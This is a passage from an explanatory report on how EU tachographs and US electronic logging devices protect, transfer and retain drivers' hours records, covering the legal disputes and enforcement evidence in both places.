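The authorities depend on the operator, which is a weakness because the firm under inspection keeps the evidence. But downloading must not alter or delete the stored data, so the original stays in the vehicle unit until new records overwrite it. An officer who distrusts the operator's copy can make a second one from the truck and compare the two.

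### What the signature on a file proves

Officers can tell whether someone has edited a file by checking its digital signatures, without going back to the truck. During a download, the vehicle unit and the driver card each sign their own data with their own secret key. The operator receives the data, the signatures and certificates containing the matching public keys.

A public key is only useful if the inspector knows whose it is. Otherwise, an operator could invent a tachograph on an office computer, generate a pair of keys for it and sign whatever record it liked. The certificates prevent this. A European authority vouches for the public key of each national authority, which in turn vouches for the keys of individual tachographs and cards. The inspector's software works down this chain:

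1. It uses the European public key, which it already has, to check the national authority's certificate.
2. It uses the national authority's public key to check the certificate of the vehicle unit or card.
3. It uses the device's public key to check the signature on each part of the file.

If an operator changes a driving time from 4 hours 50 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes, the last check fails. If the operator signs the changed record with its own key, the second check fails because no national authority has certified that key.

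Because of these signatures, the law can let operators choose how to download the data. The download key, depot terminal and mobile network only carry files that the tachograph or card has already signed. A cheap key with faulty software might damage or lose a file, but it can't produce a false one that passes the checks.

A valid signature doesn't show that the data was accurate when the device recorded it. The motion sensor may have supplied false readings, and although the record shows whose card was in the slot, a colleague may have been driving.

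A signature also doesn't show that the operator has handed over everything. The law's definition of downloading includes copying only part of the data, and the vehicle unit signs each day's activities separately. An operator could leave out Tuesday, and the signatures for Monday and Wednesday would remain valid. The officer therefore has to look for gaps in the odometer readings, which the vehicle unit stores whenever someone inserts or withdraws a driver card. If the reading was 412,300 kilometres on Monday evening and 412,900 on Wednesday morning, the truck covered 600 kilometres that are missing from the operator's records.

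Driver cards provide another way to find missing records. When a driver inserts his card, the vehicle unit copies from it the registration number of the last truck he used and the time he withdrew the card from that truck. An officer reading one truck's file can therefore discover a second truck that the operator did not mention.

### Keeping the files for a year

Under the 2006 regulation, operators must keep downloaded data for at least 12 months "following recording". The RSA tells Irish operators to keep it for at least a year from the date of downloading. If a driver works on 2 March 2026 and the operator copies his card on 29 March, the regulation requires the operator to keep that day's record until 2 March 2027, and the RSA's advice extends this to 29 March 2027.

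The vehicle unit's memory covers roughly the same year, so for most of the retention period there are two copies of the truck's record, one in the office and one in the cab. But the driver's manual entries stay on the card for only a few weeks, and after that the operator may have the only copy. Drivers can ask the operator for a copy of the data from their card, with a printed version, so a driver who suspects that his employer will blame him for a breach can keep his own evidence.

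The law forbids anyone to falsify, conceal, suppress or destroy tachograph data, but member states set the penalties. According to Auto.cz, Czech transport authorities can impose fines of up to 350,000 crowns, or about €14,000, for neglecting the administrative duties. It says operators must analyse the files as well as store them, and deal with any violations by their drivers. The 2006 regulation likewise requires operators to check regularly that their drivers comply.

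### When a truck changes hands or a unit fails

A fixed interval doesn't protect the record if the operator loses access to the truck before the 90 days are over. The European regulations cover this only in general terms, by requiring the operator to download often enough to obtain all the data about its own activities. British law, which still applies a version of the European rules, is more specific. The statutory provision *Vehicle units* requires an operator to download all the relevant data in four situations:

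- immediately before it transfers control of the vehicle to someone else;
- without delay when it permanently removes the unit from the vehicle;
- without delay when it learns that the unit is malfunctioning, unless the malfunction makes a download impossible;
- without delay when it can foresee that the unit is about to erase data in normal operation.

An operator has control of a vehicle while it can decide who may drive the vehicle, when, and for what purpose. This definition also covers hired trucks. A haulier that rents a truck for three weeks never reaches the 90-day limit, but it must download the vehicle unit before returning the truck.

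The British provision also covers trucks that stand idle. Suppose an operator downloads a unit on 1 March 2026. If the operator uses the truck at any time in the next 90 days, the next download is due by 30 May. If the truck stays in the yard until 15 June, a new 90-day period begins that day and ends on 12 September. The British rule differs from the European preamble in that the May deadline still applies to a truck that runs only on weekdays.

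After a truck is sold, the company lock prevents the new owner's company card from reading the previous operator's driver data. The vehicle unit can store only a limited number of locks, and when it removes an old one to make room, the data it protected becomes unlocked. The previous operator can still read its data with its own card, but only if the new owner gives it access to the truck. An inspector with a control card can read the data whether or not it is locked, but must first find the truck.

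## How does a US electronic logging device hand over its data?

The driver starts every transfer from an ELD, after an inspector asks for the log. Three of the four permitted methods send the file to a government server, and the inspector opens it from there. The fourth uses a USB stick and is the only one that works without an internet connection.

The technical rules are in Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (Part 395, Subpart B, Appendix A). FMCSA, the US truck-safety regulator, wrote them and also publishes guidance as questions and answers. Its *ELD Data Transfer FAQs* (2022) replaced a 2018 version on 10 March 2022.

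### Two pairs of methods

An ELD must support either telematics transfer, by both web services and email, or local transfer, by both USB 2.0 and Bluetooth. According to guidance from FMCSA (2022), manufacturers may add other methods to a complete pair, but they can't substitute a mixed pair such as web services and USB.

This makes sense because states may differ in what their inspectors can receive. Each state must accept one telematics method and one local method but may choose which, according to *Clarification on ELD connectivity requirements* (2016), an article in the trucking magazine CCJ. If a state chose email and Bluetooth, its inspectors couldn't receive a file from a device that offered only web services and USB. A device with both telematics methods or both local methods works in every state.

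Every ELD must also have a display or a printer as a backup. The inspector must be able to read the information without climbing into the truck, according to the FMCSA guidance reproduced in J. J. Keller's *395.24 Driver responsibilities in general*.

The file is the same for every transfer method and covers the current day and the previous seven days. According to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Test Plan and Procedures* (2017), it lists the driver's hours, the drivers and trucks involved, comments, logins and logouts, engine starts and stops, and the device's own malfunctions. One section covers driving that the device recorded while nobody was logged in, which an inspector can use to spot a driver who logged out to hide hours at the wheel.

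The file may be incomplete for a driver who works for two operators, because American drivers have a separate account with each operator, whereas European drivers carry one card from truck to truck. According to J. J. Keller, the American driver can bring a printout from the other operator, have the data transferred if the two systems are compatible, or type in the missing hours by hand.

### From the cab to the inspector's screen

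| Method | Internet connection | Inspector's code | Where the file goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web services | The ELD's own | Driver enters it | FMCSA's server |
| Email | The ELD's own | Driver enters it | FMCSA's server, through a fixed FMCSA address |
| Bluetooth | The inspector's, shared with the ELD | Driver enters it | FMCSA's server |
| USB 2.0 | None | Not needed to find the file | The inspector's USB stick, then the inspector's computer |

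FMCSA prefers web services because it considers them the fastest and most efficient method. FMCSA's *Using ELDs to Transfer Electronic Driver Logs*, a guide for drivers, and FMCSA's *ELD Provider Training*, a course for manufacturers, describe the two ends of the process:

1. The inspector asks for a transfer by web services and gives the driver a code. At the roadside, this is the inspector's own code. In an investigation of the operator, it is a code for the investigation.
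2. The driver selects web services on the ELD, types the code into a comment field and starts the transfer.
3. The ELD connects to FMCSA's server and submits the log file, the comment and a client certificate, which is an electronic identity document that the device's provider has registered with FMCSA.
4. The server checks that the device is on FMCSA's register and that the file meets the technical specification. If it finds errors, it reports them back to the ELD.
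5. The inspector finds the file with a program called eRODS (Electronic Records of Duty Status), which displays the log and flags possible violations.

The code is a label that helps the inspector find the right file on the server, not a password. The driver releases the log, so the inspector doesn't need anything like the European control card to unlock it.

The file does not have to come directly from the truck. FMCSA (2017) allows the ELD to start the transfer and the provider's server to deliver the file, as long as the roadside request or investigation triggered the transfer. This suits providers that already store their customers' logs centrally, but the inspector may then be reading a file that the provider's server assembled.

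To send the log by email, the driver selects a different menu item and enters the same code. The ELD then writes an email with the device's registration details in the subject line and the inspector's code in the body, attaches the log and sends it to an FMCSA address. The driver can't send the log to the inspector's own inbox. FMCSA's system processes the message and replies with a confirmation or a list of errors.

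Bluetooth requires more cooperation between the driver and the inspector. The inspector turns on Bluetooth on a laptop or other device, the driver selects Bluetooth on the ELD, and they confirm the pairing, sometimes with a passcode. The inspector's device then shares its internet connection with the ELD, which submits the file to FMCSA's server as it would by web services. FMCSA (2017) warns that this connection may reach only FMCSA's server, so the ELD has to supply the file without fetching anything from the provider's computers.

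For a USB transfer, the inspector unlocks an encrypted stick and hands it to the driver. The driver plugs it into the ELD, which checks that the stick contains a configuration file from the authorities, and then starts the transfer. The driver returns the stick, and the inspector opens the file in eRODS on a computer. The computer also validates the file, which the server does in the other three methods.

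### When the transfer fails

If one transfer method fails and another is available, the inspector can try that one or use the display or printout, according to FMCSA (2022). The display and printout show the driver's hours, but eRODS then has no file to analyse, so the inspector has to look for violations by eye.

Whether the failure counts against the device depends on whose connection is down. If both the inspector and the driver are offline, FMCSA (2017) tells the inspector to use the display or printout. If only the ELD is offline, the inspector may report it as potentially non-compliant. A telematics device must be able to connect reliably on its own wherever an inspection takes place, so one that relies on roadside Wi-Fi may not meet the rule.

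Without mobile coverage, a telematics device can't send its file, and neither can a local device over Bluetooth. A USB stick would still work if the truck has a local device and the state has equipped its inspectors for USB. The USB transfer can also fail, for example if nobody has installed the configuration file or if the ELD can't read the stick's format.

Poor coverage can also cause problems before the transfer begins. Some ELDs rely on an internet or Bluetooth link to the truck's engine computer, which FMCSA (2017) allows as long as the driver's record is always available and up to date. If it isn't, the driver may receive a citation for an hours violation or for operating without an ELD.

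An ELD must also monitor its own data transfer function, according to FMCSA's *ELD Malfunctions and Data Diagnostic Events FAQs* (2022). Under Appendix A, it checks the function at least once every seven days. After a failed check it must test again at least daily, and if the next three checks also fail, it records a malfunction. The driver then has 24 hours to tell the operator, which has eight days to repair or replace the device, according to the Texas Food and Fuel Association's *FMCSA Updated Frequently Asked Questions on Electronic Logging Devices*. Drivers switch to paper logs if the fault prevents the ELD from recording and showing their hours accurately. If only the transfer function is broken, they can keep using the ELD until it is repaired.

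An American driver gains less from a failed transfer than a European driver does from a blocked roadside signal, because the American inspector has already stopped the truck and can ask to see the screen. Repeated failures also show up in FMCSA's records, because the agency counts successful and failed transfers to its server by device, method and operator. It shares these figures with providers to help them find faults. The figures exclude USB transfers, which don't pass through the server.

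### How the check values work

The check values for an ELD's events, lines and files are only slightly more elaborate than a sum of digits.

To calculate the value for an event, the ELD converts the characters in ten fields into numbers and adds them up. The fields include the event type, date and time, mileage, position and driver's username. Digits count as themselves, and each letter has a fixed value. The ELD writes the total in binary and keeps the last eight digits. It moves the first three of these to the end, then changes each 0 to a 1 and each 1 to a 0 in the resulting first two and last two digits.

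Suppose a driver starts driving at 12:30, and the characters in the record add up to 523. The calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 523 in binary | 1000001011 |
| Last eight digits | 00001011 |
| First three digits moved to the end | 01011000 |
| First two and last two digits reversed | 10011011 |

In the hexadecimal notation that the file uses, the result is 9B.

The record contains a 3, the code for driving. If someone changes this to 1, the code for off duty, the total falls from 523 to 521 and the correct check value changes from 9B to 8B. As with the digit sum, a forger can recalculate the check value and replace it. He could also avoid the calculation by changing the time from 12:30 to 12:32 as well, which returns the total to 523 and makes the original check value correct for the false record.

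The check value for a line covers all of its characters in much the same way, and the one for the file starts from the sum of the line values. Together they protect reasonably well against transmission errors. An event's check value has only 256 possibilities, so on its own it would miss about one random error in 256.

### What the certificates add

ELD providers do use secret keys, but for a different purpose than tachographs do. Each provider needs a pair of keys, one secret and one public, and registers with FMCSA a certificate containing the public key. According to FMCSA, the ELD presents the certificate when it connects to the web service, uses it to sign emails, and needs it to calculate an "authentication value" that goes into every file, including those on USB sticks.

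When an ELD sends its data by email, it encrypts the message with FMCSA's public key, so that only FMCSA can read it, and signs it with the provider's secret key. FMCSA decrypts the message with its own secret key and checks the signature with the provider's public key, as FMCSA's *ELD Data Transfer Requirements* sets out.

The authentication value gives weaker protection, because providers design the calculation themselves. In an example from FMCSA (2017), the value may cover the entire file or only a few fields. If a provider includes only the registration number and the date, someone could rewrite the driving times without changing the value. When registering a device, the provider must give FMCSA a procedure for checking the values.

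ELD keys also identify the source of a file less precisely than tachograph keys do. Every tachograph vehicle unit has its own key, whereas an ELD provider may use one key pair for all its devices. With a shared key, a valid signature shows only that the file came from someone with the provider's secret key, not which truck produced it, and anyone who extracted the key from one device could sign files for all the others. A provider may also issue its own certificate, but this is a smaller weakness because FMCSA can tell from its register which public key belongs to which provider.

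### Edits before the transfer

Neither check values nor signatures can show whether a log was honest when the ELD or the provider's server created the file.

Appendix A handles edits differently, by requiring the device to keep a history. Each event has a sequence number, a status that shows whether a later version has replaced it, and a code for its origin, such as an automatic recording or an entry by the driver. If an operator wants to change a log, it proposes the edit and the driver accepts or rejects it. If a driver forgets to log out of "on duty" before going to bed and corrects this the next morning, a compliant file contains both versions, and the inspector can see who made the change.

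This works only if the software follows the rules. A provider with access to the stored records could delete three hours of driving, renumber the remaining events, recalculate the check values and sign the result with its genuine key. The file would pass every test described above. FMCSA's File Validator, which providers use to test their files, wouldn't detect the deletion either, because it checks only the format. Changing the transfer method wouldn't help, because the records are falsified before they are sent. In November 2026 US officials said they had seen fake logs uploaded during roadside inspections, according to Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown*.

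A tachograph stores and signs the record inside one device, whereas an ELD's record may stay on the provider's computers for days before anyone generates a file from it. To find a deletion, an inspector needs outside evidence, such as a fuel receipt from a town that the truck couldn't have reached in the logged driving time.

### Why FMCSA allowed a local option

FMCSA dropped the requirement for a mobile connection from its final rule mainly because of cost. CCJ reported in January 2016 that the change was meant to allow cheaper devices. An ELD that sends its own data needs a mobile subscription, which an owner-driver with one truck may not otherwise need. Under the final rule, a trucker could comply with a device that had only Bluetooth and a USB port, and avoid the monthly fee.

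FMCSA added the compulsory display or printout so that inspectors could see the data even where connectivity was limited. Its 2014 proposal also included QR codes, which an inspector would scan from the screen, and TransferJet, a radio link that works over a few centimetres. The agency removed both after receiving comments, to simplify the rule and make enforcement more uniform. It said that removing them didn't affect the price of a device, which suggests that the savings from a local ELD come mostly from the subscription.

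Drivers and their associations had also objected to surveillance. FMCSA addressed comments on vehicle tracking and real-time transmission in the final rule's discussion of harassment. The rule doesn't require an ELD to report a truck's position in real time to the operator or anyone else. A local device can store its log without transmitting it until an inspector asks for it, although operators can still buy a system that tracks their trucks continuously.

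With the local option, the inspector provides the internet connection or USB stick that the truck lacks. This is cheaper for the trucker, but the authorities have to equip and train inspectors for a second kind of transfer.

### Harassment and the 2011 ruling

FMCSA had already lost its 2010 rule in the dispute over surveillance. That rule required electronic recorders for operators that had seriously violated the hours limits. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small truckers, challenged it in the federal appeals court in Chicago. By law, FMCSA had to ensure that operators didn't use such devices to harass drivers. In August 2011, the court found that the agency hadn't adequately addressed this duty and vacated the whole rule. It didn't decide whether the recorders also violated drivers' constitutional right to privacy.

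A recorder that enforces the limits exactly can make it harder for a driver to stop early. A dispatcher who can see that the driver has two legal hours left may press him to use them, even if he has pulled over because he is exhausted.

Congress repeated the ban on harassment in 2012, when it ordered FMCSA to require ELDs, and the agency defined harassment in its 2015 rule. An operator harasses a driver if it uses information from the ELD to take an action that it knew, or should have known, would lead the driver to break the hours limits or to drive while ill or tired. FMCSA added a civil penalty for harassment to the penalty for the underlying violation, and gave drivers a procedure for written complaints. ELDs in fleet management systems must also have a mute function, so that messages don't wake a driver in the sleeper berth.

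The definition covers only pressure that results in a violation. If a dispatcher uses the log to nag a rested driver about a long lunch, the driver may feel harassed, but the operator hasn't broken this rule.

### What the authorities may do with the logs

Under the 2012 statute, now in section 31137 of Title 49 of the US Code, the Secretary of Transportation may use ELD data only to enforce motor carrier safety rules and related regulations, and must protect the confidentiality of any personal data this reveals. The Secretary must also ensure that enforcement personnel use the data only to check compliance with the hours limits. This last restriction is narrower than the first, and the statute doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. On a strict reading, an inspector who notices from a log that a truck was speeding couldn't use the log as evidence of speeding.

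These limits apply to the authorities. They don't stop an operator from using the logs to plan its business, or a court from ordering the operator to produce them in a lawsuit after a crash.

The device also records position imprecisely. Appendix A requires it to record the truck's position to within about a mile, at least once an hour while the truck is moving. When a driver uses the truck for personal travel, the recorded position is accurate only to within about ten miles, which may reveal the town the driver visited but not the address.

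FMCSA doesn't keep the log after an inspection unless there is a violation, according to the Kansas Highway Patrol's *ELD Rule Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). The operator therefore holds the long-term record, which it must keep for only six months, half the European minimum. An investigator who arrives in September may find that the operator has lawfully deleted the logs from February.

OOIDA and two drivers also challenged the new rule in the same court, and lost on 31 October 2016. They argued that the statute required a fully automatic device, whereas drivers still have to enter on an ELD whether they are working or resting. The court replied that a device that could detect this automatically would intrude much more on drivers' privacy, which the statute also protects. It also accepted the agency's definition of harassment, its cost-benefit analysis, and its measures to protect personal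 data.

Lastly, the drivers argued that the recorders amounted to an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which normally requires officials to get a warrant. US courts make an exception for closely regulated industries if the government has a substantial interest, inspections without a warrant are necessary to serve it, and the rules restrict inspectors enough to take the place of a warrant. The court held that trucking was such an industry and that the ELD rule met these conditions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

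### The revision due in November 2026

FMCSA has been considering changes to the rule since September 2022, when it asked for comments in *Electronic Logging Device Revisions* (2022). The agency received more than a thousand comments. Land Line's *ELD revision proposal expected in 2025* (2024) reported that the agency planned to publish a proposal in June 2025, but it missed that date. Land Line's *Flurry of rules from FMCSA headed your way?* (2026) reports that the agency's latest agenda lists the proposal for November 2026.

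FMCSA had still not published its proposal when Land Line, OOIDA's magazine, ran *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) after 18 November. The magazine expected the proposal before the end of the month and described its contents as unclear. Even if FMCSA publishes on time, the current transfer rules will remain in force until the agency has considered comments and issued a final rule.

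The 2022 notice gives some idea of what might change. It covered technical specifications, malfunctions, the certification and removal of devices, and the exemption for older engines, which the government has since decided to keep. According to the compliance consultancy Trucksafe, the agency's questions on data transfer included whether the output file could contain more data points. More data about each event could make inconsistencies easier to spot, but a provider that controls the software could falsify the new fields too.

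In June 2026, FMCSA stopped requiring drivers to keep the ELD's user manual in the truck, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA drops rule requiring trucks maintain printed ELD manual* (2026). Besides the manual, the Kansas Highway Patrol's list of required documents includes a separate sheet with step-by-step instructions for transferring the log to an inspector.

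## Have remote reading and electronic transfer improved enforcement?

Remote readers let European officers query many more trucks than they could stop, but published figures don't establish how much more often the selected trucks are breaking the rules than other trucks. Authorities tend to publish one total for all checks, without separating trucks stopped because of their roadside signal from those stopped for other reasons. In the United States, a study of the ELD mandate found better compliance with the hours limits but no measurable fall in crashes. The study measured the effect of having a recorder, not of sending its data electronically.

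### Trials of the radio link

Motorway tolling already used the 5.8 GHz radio standard (DSRC) when the European Union chose it for the tachograph. Reading a truck from a patrol car is a different task from charging one at a toll gate, so the Joint Research Centre hired the manufacturer Q-Free to build a prototype. The Centre's *Proof of Concept (PoC) of the remote interrogation for the smart tachograph* (2017) reports that the prototype worked in tests and that the Centre showed it to visitors in May 2016. A related feasibility study, *Application and performance of CEN-DSRC to the smart tachograph* (2018), analysed the range achievable on real roads, the transmission error rate and the time needed for one exchange.

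Tests of the radio standard have continued since. The European standards body CEN (2026) has drafted a report on two weeks of measurements at the Centre's site in Ispra, Italy, in August 2024. The engineers examined how the effect of interference on the equipment varies with the interference's direction and bandwidth.

All of this work concerns whether the message gets through. A perfect radio link can still lead an officer to stop the wrong truck.

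The same limitation applies to a police demonstration on the A1 motorway between Florence and Bologna. Italian officers read signals from up to 80 trucks in 20 minutes, or one every 15 seconds, according to trans.iNFO's *80 trucks checked in 20 minutes. Southern European services test new equipment*. The figure counts signals read rather than trucks inspected, and it doesn't show how many of those trucks deserved a closer look.

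### Which countries have readers

European law gave member states until 19 August 2024 to equip their control authorities with remote tachograph readers. On that day, trans.iNFO's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* named 11 member states where at least some officers had readers. Hungary and Lithuania had none, although Lithuania expected its first in early 2025. The article didn't cover the other 14 of the 27 member states, so between 11 and 25 may have had readers in time.

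The two trans.iNFO articles give these starting dates:

| Year | Authorities that received or began using readers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Netherlands (August), Poland (November) |
| 2022 | Germany (April, after tests in Saxony), Denmark (May), Great Britain (August) |
| 2023 | Belgium (February), France (May), Italy (June) |
| 2024 | Austria (February), Spain's Civil Guard (October) |
| 2025 | Germany's federal transport office (nationwide use, February) |

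Czechia and Finland also had readers by the deadline. According to the 2024 article, the Catalan police did too, but the later article dates their eight devices to May 2025. The later article also adds Sweden to the list and says that some countries had still not complied.

A country can appear on this list with very few devices. Spain's transport ministry gave the Civil Guard 30, and Finland had about one per control station. Bulgaria's road transport agency had seven in March 2026, according to Darik News' *Контрол на пътя* (2026). Cost may be part of the reason. A reader for the Czech region of Olomouc cost almost 400,000 crowns (about €16,000), according to Centrum.cz's *Posvítí si na povinné přestávky. Inspektoři dostali posilu pro kontroly řidičů*. It was the region's second, so inspectors can now watch two places, or both directions of traffic, at once.

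Most of these readers are portable. The European Labour Authority's *DSRC-RP Technology for Remote Enforcement of Smart Tachograph* (2025), a good-practice description that the manufacturer Continental supplied, covers the company's own reader. An officer can put the antenna on a tripod or the roof of a patrol car and read trucks up to 40 metres away. The software marks each item in the message green or red and sounds an alarm for red. The inspectors in Olomouc say their device reaches 100 metres.

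Some authorities have begun to mount readers permanently above the road. *Remote Tachograph Monitoring System*, presented in 2023 by Tommaso Scubla of the technology company in Italy's main motorway group, describes a system in which the reader hangs from a gantry, a camera photographs each truck, and a central server alerts a patrol waiting at a parking area further on. One patrol can then check trucks without anyone pointing an antenna. Poland switched on its first fixed stations in November 2026, on the S7 expressway, according to Interia Motoryzacja's *Nowa pułapka na kierowców ciężarówek. Zdalna kontrola działa na trasie S7*. They monitor traffic towards both Kraków and Kielce, day and night (Auto Świat's *Uruchomili system DSRC na drodze S7. Sam wybiera pojazdy do kontroli*).

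Fixed stations can read every equipped truck on a road, so they remove the limit on how many trucks officers can query. The number of officers available to stop and inspect flagged trucks then limits enforcement.

### Are flagged trucks more likely to be in breach?

Continental, which sells the readers, says in its entry for the European Labour Authority that officers generally found more infringements, especially of the most serious kind, in trucks they had stopped because of the signal. The company describes this as qualitative feedback, and no quantitative assessment is available yet.

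In early 2026, a remote alert led Czech inspectors to a Slovak haulier's truck. They downloaded the tachograph data and found 45 violations in 18 days of driving between Germany and Slovakia. One inspector told Centrum.cz that even two drivers would have struggled to cover the route legally in that time. Such cases are limited evidence that alerts improve enforcement, because inspectorates publicise their best cases and random stops also turn up bad offenders.

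Bulgaria has published results that come closer to a test. On 27 February and 11 March 2026, inspectors equipped with antennas checked 108 trucks and buses in the regions of Blagoevgrad, Plovdiv and Haskovo and found 27 violations. Fifteen concerned tachographs or drivers' hours, such as driving without a card or with someone else's. The other twelve included technical defects and missing licences, which remote reading can't detect. The agency concluded that the antennas had made its checks significantly more effective.

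That conclusion needs a comparison with trucks stopped in the ordinary way. The nearest available figure comes from the Targovishte region, where police and inspectors found violations in 22% of the heavy vehicles they checked in one week, according to 24 Chasa's *С нови антени хващат дистанционно нарушения от тахографите на автобуси и камиони* (2026). The antenna checks found 27 violations among 108 vehicles, so at most 25% were in breach, and fewer if some vehicles had more than one violation. That difference is small, since chance could move a rate of 25% by about eight percentage points either way in a sample of 108. The checks also took place in different regions, and Targovishte's included the labour inspectorate, so the officers may have looked for different offences. The Bulgarian figures therefore can't show whether the antennas helped.

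Larger samples exist, but without the split between signal-led and other checks:

| Checks | Vehicles | Found in breach | How officers chose the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, three regions, two days in 2026 | 108 | At most 27 (25%) | With antennas |
| Bulgaria, Targovishte, one week in 2026 | Not given | 22% | Not given |
| Czechia, January to August 2026 | 10,987 | 2,297 (21%) | Not given |
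| Belgium, 2025 | 20,456 | 1,618 (8%) | Not given |

The Belgian figures in The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025* (2026) are weak evidence for better targeting. Inspectors checked 30% fewer vehicles than in 2015 but recorded 75% more offences, or two and a half times as many per vehicle checked. However, the newspaper describes a rise over many years, and Belgium only received readers in 2023. Inspectors may also have become better at finding several offences in one record. In 2025, they found an average of 4.2 offences in each vehicle that was in breach.

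A fair test would be easy to run. Suppose officers read 1,000 trucks and the signal flags 50. They stop all 50 and find 30 in breach. They also stop 50 of the other 950 at random and find 10 in breach. The signal has then tripled the yield of a stop, from 20% to 60%. But if 20% of all the unflagged trucks are in breach, 190 offenders have driven past, and the signal has picked out only 30 of 220. An authority needs both results, because the first tells it whether to follow the signal and the second tells it how many random stops to keep. (These numbers are invented.)

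The test should include only trucks that can be read remotely. Trucks with smart tachographs are newer on average, and their operators may be more or less law-abiding than operators of old trucks. If officers compared flagged trucks with all other traffic, the result would partly reflect the age of the trucks.

National reports to Brussels won't soon show whether these tools have improved enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026) sets out a new reporting form, on which each country must state how many remote readers its officers have. Countries must also report the number of checks prompted by an operator's risk rating (a score based on its past infringements) and the number of "clean" checks, in which officers found nothing wrong. But the form has no field for how many trucks were read remotely, flagged, or stopped because of the signal,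 and it doesn't split clean checks by the reason for the stop.

The form applies from the 2027–2028 reporting period. Countries must submit their data by 30 September 2029, and the Commission took almost another year to publish its last report. If the next one takes as long, the first official count of readers will appear around September 2030, six years after the deadline for having them.

### Enforcement across the EU in 2021 and 2022

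The European Commission's *implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024) has the most recent EU-wide results. The first readers arrived in the Netherlands, Poland, Germany and Denmark during that period. The Commission mentions remote detection as a way to select vehicles but gives no results for it.

| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles checked at the roadside | 4.11 million | 3.56 million |
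| Operators checked at their premises | 58,300 | 84,128 |
| Offences per 100 working days checked, roadside | 1.82 | 2.11 |
| Offences per 100 working days checked, premises | 2.59 | 3.81 |
| Sets of equipment for analysing tachograph records | 13,031 | 8,336 |

The roadside rate is the number of offences per 100 days of a driver's records, so it can't be compared with the share of vehicles in breach in Belgium or Czechia. Roadside officers examined about 19 days of records per driver.

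Officers stopped fewer vehicles and found more offences, as one would expect if they had become better at choosing which vehicles to stop. But the offence rate rose by only 16% at the roadside, where officers use the remote readers, and by 47% at operators' premises, where they don't. Something other than remote reading must therefore explain most of the increase. The European Union had tightened several of the rules in August 2020, and the pandemic disrupted transport and inspections in the earlier period.

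The figures for offences involving the recording equipment itself, which the signal was designed to reveal, are more encouraging. These offences rose from 9% to 12% of a growing total, or from about 200,000 to 360,000. However, the category includes innocent malfunctions as well as manipulation, and the Commission's figures combine roadside and premises checks.

Officers checking months of downloaded files at operators' premises find 80% more offences per day of records than officers at the roadside. The Commission concludes that targeted checks at premises are more efficient than random roadside ones. The higher rate may be due to the targeting rather than the fuller records, because officers can choose to visit operators with a bad history. Some offences are also found mainly at premises, such as missing driving-time records, which make up almost a third of the offences found there. Without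 them, the premises rate would fall to about 2.6, still above the roadside rate, although the roadside figure also includes some missing records.

Despite this, officers still do most of their checking on the road. About 65% of the working days they examined in 2021–2022 were roadside checks, as the Commission's totals imply. (Its own figure of 53% matches a simple average of the national percentages, in which Malta counts as much as Germany.)

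The fall in equipment may limit what remote readers can achieve, because an officer who stops a flagged truck still has to analyse its records. The European Commission reports that the capacity to do this is still declining, and its *Social rules in road transport* (2024) gives national figures. Germany had 14,761 officers involved in checks, of whom 2,980 could analyse digital records. In Croatia, the figures were 244 and 36. In Denmark and Finland, more officers were trained to analyse records than took part in checks, so countries probably didn't all count the same way.

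Europe is nevertheless a good place to isolate the effect of data collection, because new trucks had needed digital recorders for 13 years before the roadside signal was introduced, and countries acquired readers at different times. A researcher could compare roadside offence rates before and after each country got its first readers, using countries without readers as a control. The results would be rough, because even a country with only seven readers would count as equipped, and offence rates range from 0.08 to 12.40 between member states for reasons largely unrelated to remote reading.

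### How American inspectors receive the logs

In February 2018, five weeks before full enforcement of the ELD mandate, Kerri Wirachowsky of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of enforcement agencies, said that most US inspectors planned to use web services to transfer data. She had not yet heard of anyone using USB or local transfer, according to FleetOwner's *Transfer 'mechanism' for ELD data remains a sticking point* (2018). Her remarks predate full enforcement, so they don't show which methods inspectors have used in the eight years since.

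Inspectors could already receive logs electronically before the ELD rule. Drivers with the older type of automatic recorder could email them a complete logbook as a PDF, and in bad weather inspectors could look over the truck first and then read the log in their own vehicle. The ELD rule replaced this with an upload to FMCSA's server, a code and the eRODS program, which most inspectors had hardly used. The new method was more secure but, at first, less familiar. In the longer run, it gave inspectors a file that software can search for violations, unlike the PDF.

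A reliable failure rate would have to come from FMCSA's own count of transfers, although that count omits drivers who show the inspector their screen without attempting a transfer. It would also need to separate failures by cause, because a gap in mobile coverage, a mistyped code and a defective device need different fixes.

Operators installed the recorders faster than inspectors learned to collect the data. In a February 2018 survey by the research firm CarrierLists, 93% of operators were using ELDs. Long-haul fleets had been at around 95% since the December deadline, and regional fleets caught up after January. At the time, FleetOwner's sources knew of only eleven states actively enforcing the mandate, though there may have been more. The survey did not measure whether drivers kept to the hours limits.

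### Hours violations and crashes after the mandate

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested how the electronic recorder mandate affected drivers in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021). The mandate changed little for the many large operators that had used electronic recorders for years, while most small operators had to switch from paper. The researchers used federal inspection and crash data to compare how the two groups changed when the mandate took effect. This comparison helps separate the mandate's effect from anything that affected all trucking, such as a recession or a hard winter.

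Small operators' drivers committed fewer hours violations after the switch, as FMCSA had intended. Their crashes didn't fall measurably relative to those of large operators' drivers, and they received more citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding. The researchers suggest that drivers were trying to make up for lost time. A driver who had used paper logs to stretch an 11-hour day to 12 now had to cover the same distance in 11 hours or earn less.

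This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it has limits. Small operators may differ from large ones in other ways that mattered in 2018, such as how they responded to a change in freight prices. Crashes are also rare for any one operator, so the study could have missed a small improvement, and FMCSA had forecast only a fairly modest one. Finally, inspectors can record only the violations that appear in a log. Paper logs hid some excess driving, so hours violations may have fallen by more than the records show, unless drivers found new ways to hide them.

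The result concerns the recorder because that is what distinguished the two groups. A small operator that moved from paper to an ELD changed at the same time how it recorded hours and how it gave those records to inspectors. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes on the improvement, but drivers had a reason to comply even if the inspector only read the screen, since the device recorded their driving automatically.

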